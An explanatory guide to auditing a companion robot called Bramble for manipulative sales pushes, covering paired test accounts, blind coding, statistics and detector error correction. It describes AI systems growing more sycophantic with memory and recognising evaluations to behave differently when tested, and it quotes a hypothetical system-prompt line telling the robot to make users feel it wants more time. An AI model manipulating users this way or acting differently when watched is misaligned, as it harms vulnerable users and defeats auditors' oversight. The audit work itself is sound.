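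Every evening test session has exactly 30 user messages, because a talkative persona would otherwise give Bramble more chances to push. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), simulated users with a personality continued past the first reply much more often than neutral ones, and the chatbots then scored higher, mainly because they had more turns in which to earn points. Every account also uses 25 replies on small talk on the morning of the session, so the session ends five replies short of the limit.

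### Six weeks with the robot

The auditor runs the accounts for six weeks and counts only the last four, so that Bramble has time to learn about its users. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, they began to see it more like their own companions.

That study concerns people's perceptions, but a system's behaviour can also change with use. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tend to agree more with users they have some context about. In *PersistBench* (2026), switching off stored memories made five models substantially less sycophantic, though they still failed about 30 per cent of the time. In US PIRG's latest toy tests, two toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk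 About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A ten-minute test of Bramble could therefore miss most of what its owners complain about.

The auditor also has to check that Bramble has learned what the persona told it. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) reports that watching political videos wasn't enough to teach TikTok a test account's supposed politics. The researchers changed the training, checked the recommendations, and dropped accounts that still failed. After two weeks, the testers ask Bramble in passing what the persona's sister is called. If either account in a pair fails, both start over.

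The testers play the same recording of a synthetic voice to both robots in a pair. Rauh and colleagues also used synthetic speech in their walk-through, along with factory-reset phones and accounts that nobody could trace to a researcher. They reopened each app after 4 and 25 hours to record its notifications, and Bramble's testers should do the same. Cameras film the robot's ears and arms, because a droop at the 55th reply could be a nonverbal attempt to persuade the user.

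Testing only the app would be cheaper but could give misleading results. Senator Blackburn's office, in questions to the maker of the Miko robot, cited a US PIRG finding that parents could set usage limits for the phone app but not for the robot.

### Blind coding and a fixed plan

An editor hides prices, shop buttons and any mention of the block in each session. Two coders then watch the session without being told whether purchases were allowed, and afterwards guess whether they were. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed and the auditors should report that.

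Coders first decide whether Bramble pushed, and only then see what the user had disclosed and decide whether Bramble exploited it. Jiang and colleagues' two annotators agreed much better on pushes (κ = 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on exploitation (κ = 0.69), which is a good reason to make pushes the main outcome. The auditor also mixes in sessions with known answers, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues did when they gave coders 51 messages scripted as dark patterns and 99 scripted as neutral.

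Before the first counted session, the auditor deposits a dated plan with an independent body, which keeps it sealed so the operator can't prepare. The plan names one main comparison because testing all four at the usual 5 per cent threshold would give up to a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests were independent and revenue made no difference.

The plan must also define what counts as a pair. Liu reported 143 pairs in the travel-agent audit, but stricter matching of the same data gave 409 and changed the size of the effect. The plan must also say in advance whether failed replies count. More than half of the messages from Liu's sales agent were refusals or hedges, so an auditor who could decide this afterwards could change the result.

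### Analysing 400 pairs of sessions

Twenty pairs of accounts, each with 20 counted weekday sessions, give 400 pairs of sessions. Suppose they turn out like this:

| | Push with purchases blocked | No push with purchases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Push with purchases allowed** | 60 | 40 |
| **No push with purchases allowed** | 15 | 285 |

Bramble pushed in 100 sessions with purchases allowed and 75 with them blocked. The difference is (40 − 15) / 400, or 6.25 percentage points.

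McNemar's test shows how easily chance could produce this. It ignores the 345 pairs in which both sessions had the same result, because they don't favour either setting. If the setting made no difference, each of the other 55 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test asks how often 55 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 15. In its simplest form, it calculates

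z = (40 − 15) / √(40 + 15) = 3.37

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The exact version of the test gives p = 0.001. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of getting exactly the observed split. Here it gives p = 0.0007. The three researchers found the exact test too cautious, but the mid-p version's false-positive rate never exceeded 5 per cent in the 9,595 scenarios they tried.

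The choice of version hardly matters for Bramble but can change the result of a small audit. In one of Liu's tests, five decisions changed, all in the same direction. The exact version, which Liu had chosen in advance, gives p = 0.0625, which is not significant. The mid-p version would give 0.031, which is significant, so an auditor who picked the version after seeing the data could choose the result.

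A bigger problem with the Bramble result is that the 400 pairs of sessions come from only 20 pairs of accounts, and Bramble will probably be about as clingy with an account on Tuesday as it was on Monday. If the sessions were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 2.7 to 9.8 points. With a correlation of just 0.05 between results from the same pair of accounts, it widens to between 1.3 and 11.3. At 0.1, the lower end almost reaches zero. Adding accounts would therefore narrow the interval more than adding evenings with the same ones.

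Suppose the correlation is 0.05 and jokes and everyday questions were equally common in both settings. The audit then shows that Bramble pushes, which is the second link. It gives moderate support to the third, that the push would be weaker if it earned no money. But Bramble also pushed in 75 sessions when it couldn't sell anything, so most of its pushing may have another cause.

The audit can't show that anybody would buy the plan. Even a test that let the personas spend money would be poor evidence of this. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) warns that if simulated customers show too little resistance, they will reward pressure that real customers ignore or punish.

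### When most alarms are false

The coders can watch 800 sessions for pushes, but the auditor also wants to find every exploitative reply, such as one that uses a persona's lonely evenings to sell the plan. The sessions contain 24,000 replies, so a detector screens them first. Suppose that 1 per cent are exploitative, and that the detector catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest:

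- It catches 192 of the 240 exploitative replies.
- It also flags 2,376 of the 23,760 harmless ones.
- Only 192 of its 2,568 flags are right, or about 7.5 per cent.

The detector is still useful, because people have to read only 2,568 replies instead of 24,000. But an auditor who published the raw flag rate would accuse Bramble of exploiting its users in 10.7 per cent of replies, more than ten times the true figure.

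Flags are much more likely to be correct at moments when bad replies are common. In the audit that De Freitas summarises, 37 per cent of goodbyes were manipulative. If the same share of Bramble's goodbyes were exploitative, about 82 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct.

If the auditor knows the detector's error rates, a standard formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the total:

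true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of exploitative replies the detector flags (0.8), and specificity is the share of harmless replies it does not flag (0.9). The formula gives (0.107 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7, or 1 per cent.

The auditor needs separate error rates for the two purchase settings. Suppose that exploitation is equally rare in both, but the detector wrongly flags 12 per cent of harmless replies when purchases are allowed, because Bramble talks about the plan more. Using the 10 per cent figure for both settings would put exploitation at 3.8 per cent with purchases allowed and 1 per cent with them blocked, so a fault in the detector would make the operator look guilty. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which applying the same correction to two models made the more accurate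 one look worse.

Estimating sensitivity is laborious when exploitation is rare. A random check of 1,000 unflagged replies would find only about two of the 48 that the detector missed. Without such checks, a low flag rate isn't reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that a near-zero flag rate from a weak AI judge is almost no evidence of the true rate.

### The company opens its records

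Suppose the operator now cooperates, and its system prompt contains the line "As the daily limit approaches, let the user feel how much you want more time". The auditor replays the test conversations with and without that line, and the pushes near the limit mostly disappear when it is removed. This makes the third link much stronger, because the replay doesn't involve a parental control.

To find out whether the line sells anything, the company removes it for 20,000 randomly chosen free households and keeps it for another 20,000. It randomises households rather than people, because a family shares one robot. Everyone can still find the plan in the app. After 90 days, the results are:

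| | Line kept | Line removed (holdout) |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Bought the plan | 720 (3.6%) | 600 (3.0%) |
| Asked for a refund | 84 | 36 |
| Refunds as a share of purchases | 11.7% | 6.0% |

The difference in purchases is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.95. One line in the prompt therefore led to about 120 extra purchases, or one for every 167 households. This supports the fourth link, that users act on the push.

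The refunds are evidence about the last link, whether users are worse off. The group that heard the pushes made 48 more refund requests, equal to 40 per cent of the extra purchases. This share is much less certain than the sales effect because the test had enough households to measure purchases, but too few to measure the share precisely. By a rough calculation, the true share could be anywhere from about 20 to 90 per cent.

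A follow-up could use the debriefing method from the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Bramble's operator could tell a random sample of buyers in both groups about the line and offer them a refund. If buyers who had heard the pushes accepted more often than the other group, that would be better evidence of regret than refund requests. A buyer who keeps the plan after learning about the line probably wanted it.

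### What can go wrong

The operator may update Bramble during the audit. Both accounts in a pair run on the same evening, so an update usually affects both, but companies often release updates to some users first. Each day, the auditor records the software version and runs the same fixed conversation on a new account. If the replies suddenly change, the audit should report the results from before and after the change separately.

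Personalisation also means that once Bramble answers the same message differently on two paired accounts, their histories differ, and one odd remark in week one could affect everything after it. The coin toss prevents this from favouring either setting on average. With only 20 pairs, however, the auditor should repeat the analysis leaving out one pair at a time, to see whether a single unusual pair produced the result.

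The operator or the model might detect the test. An operator could notice 40 new accounts that all chat for exactly 30 messages each evening, so the testers should use different homes, networks and starting times. Leading models often recognise evaluations and may behave differently when they do, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). One remedy it describes is to replay a real conversation and add the test question at the end. Bramble's testers can't insert a history into somebody else's product, but they can base their messages on donated conversations.

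Donated conversations also provide a check on the audit. If Bramble pushes ordinary users far more often than the test accounts, it may have recognised the testers. Chen and Hiniker gave their participants 13 prompts, such as a bedtime conversation, and let them choose which screenshots to share. This method suits a study of memorable moments, but an auditor estimating a rate should ask for every session on randomly chosen dates.

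Donation also avoids the worst ethical problem, which is giving a lonely person a manipulative robot as an experiment. The donors are adults who already own one. They should be able to remove any data they like, but the auditor needs to know how much they removed. The company's holdout is also easier to defend than most experiments on vulnerable people, because it removes pressure that users would otherwise have received. The company should still agree beforehand to stop the test if distressed users in the group still receiving that pressure show signs of harm.

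Children shouldn't take part in the purchase test. Adults posing as children can find many problems without them. Common Sense Media's testers judged 27 per cent of the toys' responses unsuitable for children, according to Education Week. Such tests show what a toy would say to a child, but not how attached a real child would become.

### What the audit could fairly publish

If the operator had refused to cooperate, the consumer group could publish this:

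We ran 400 matched pairs of sessions, with purchases allowed in one session of each pair and blocked in the other. In 100 of the sessions with purchases allowed and 75 of those with purchases blocked, Bramble expressed a wish for more time or closeness than its free tier allows. The difference is 6.25 per 100 sessions (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 11.3). This suggests that the chance of a sale affects what Bramble says, although the purchase block may also have made Bramble treat the user as a child. We did not test whether real users buy more or suffer harm as a result.

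With the company's records, it could add this:

The operator had instructed Bramble to make users feel, as the daily limit approached, that it wanted more time with them. In a randomised test of 40,000 households, this instruction raised purchases of the plan from 3.0% to 3.6% (difference 0.6 points, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.95). It also raised refund requests from 36 to 84. Some of the extra buyers therefore probably regretted their purchase, but we cannot say how many.

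Neither stage shows that Bramble manipulates lonely people into paying. The test accounts had no lonely people behind them, and the company's test didn't separate lonely households from the rest.

Other researchers should be able to check the result, and the operator should be able to dispute it. In their audit of data brokers' websites, Sun and colleagues required evidence for each finding that somebody else could verify by hand, such as the page address and the text on the screen. For Bramble, the group should publish:

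- the dates, software versions and full message scripts
- the original plan and every departure from it
- all four counts from the paired sessions, not just the difference
- how often the coders agreed, and how often they guessed the purchase setting
- the detector's error rates in each setting, with the number of replies people checked
- the accounts it excluded, and why
- recordings of the disputed sessions, with donors' private details removed
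- who paid for the audit, and the operator's reply
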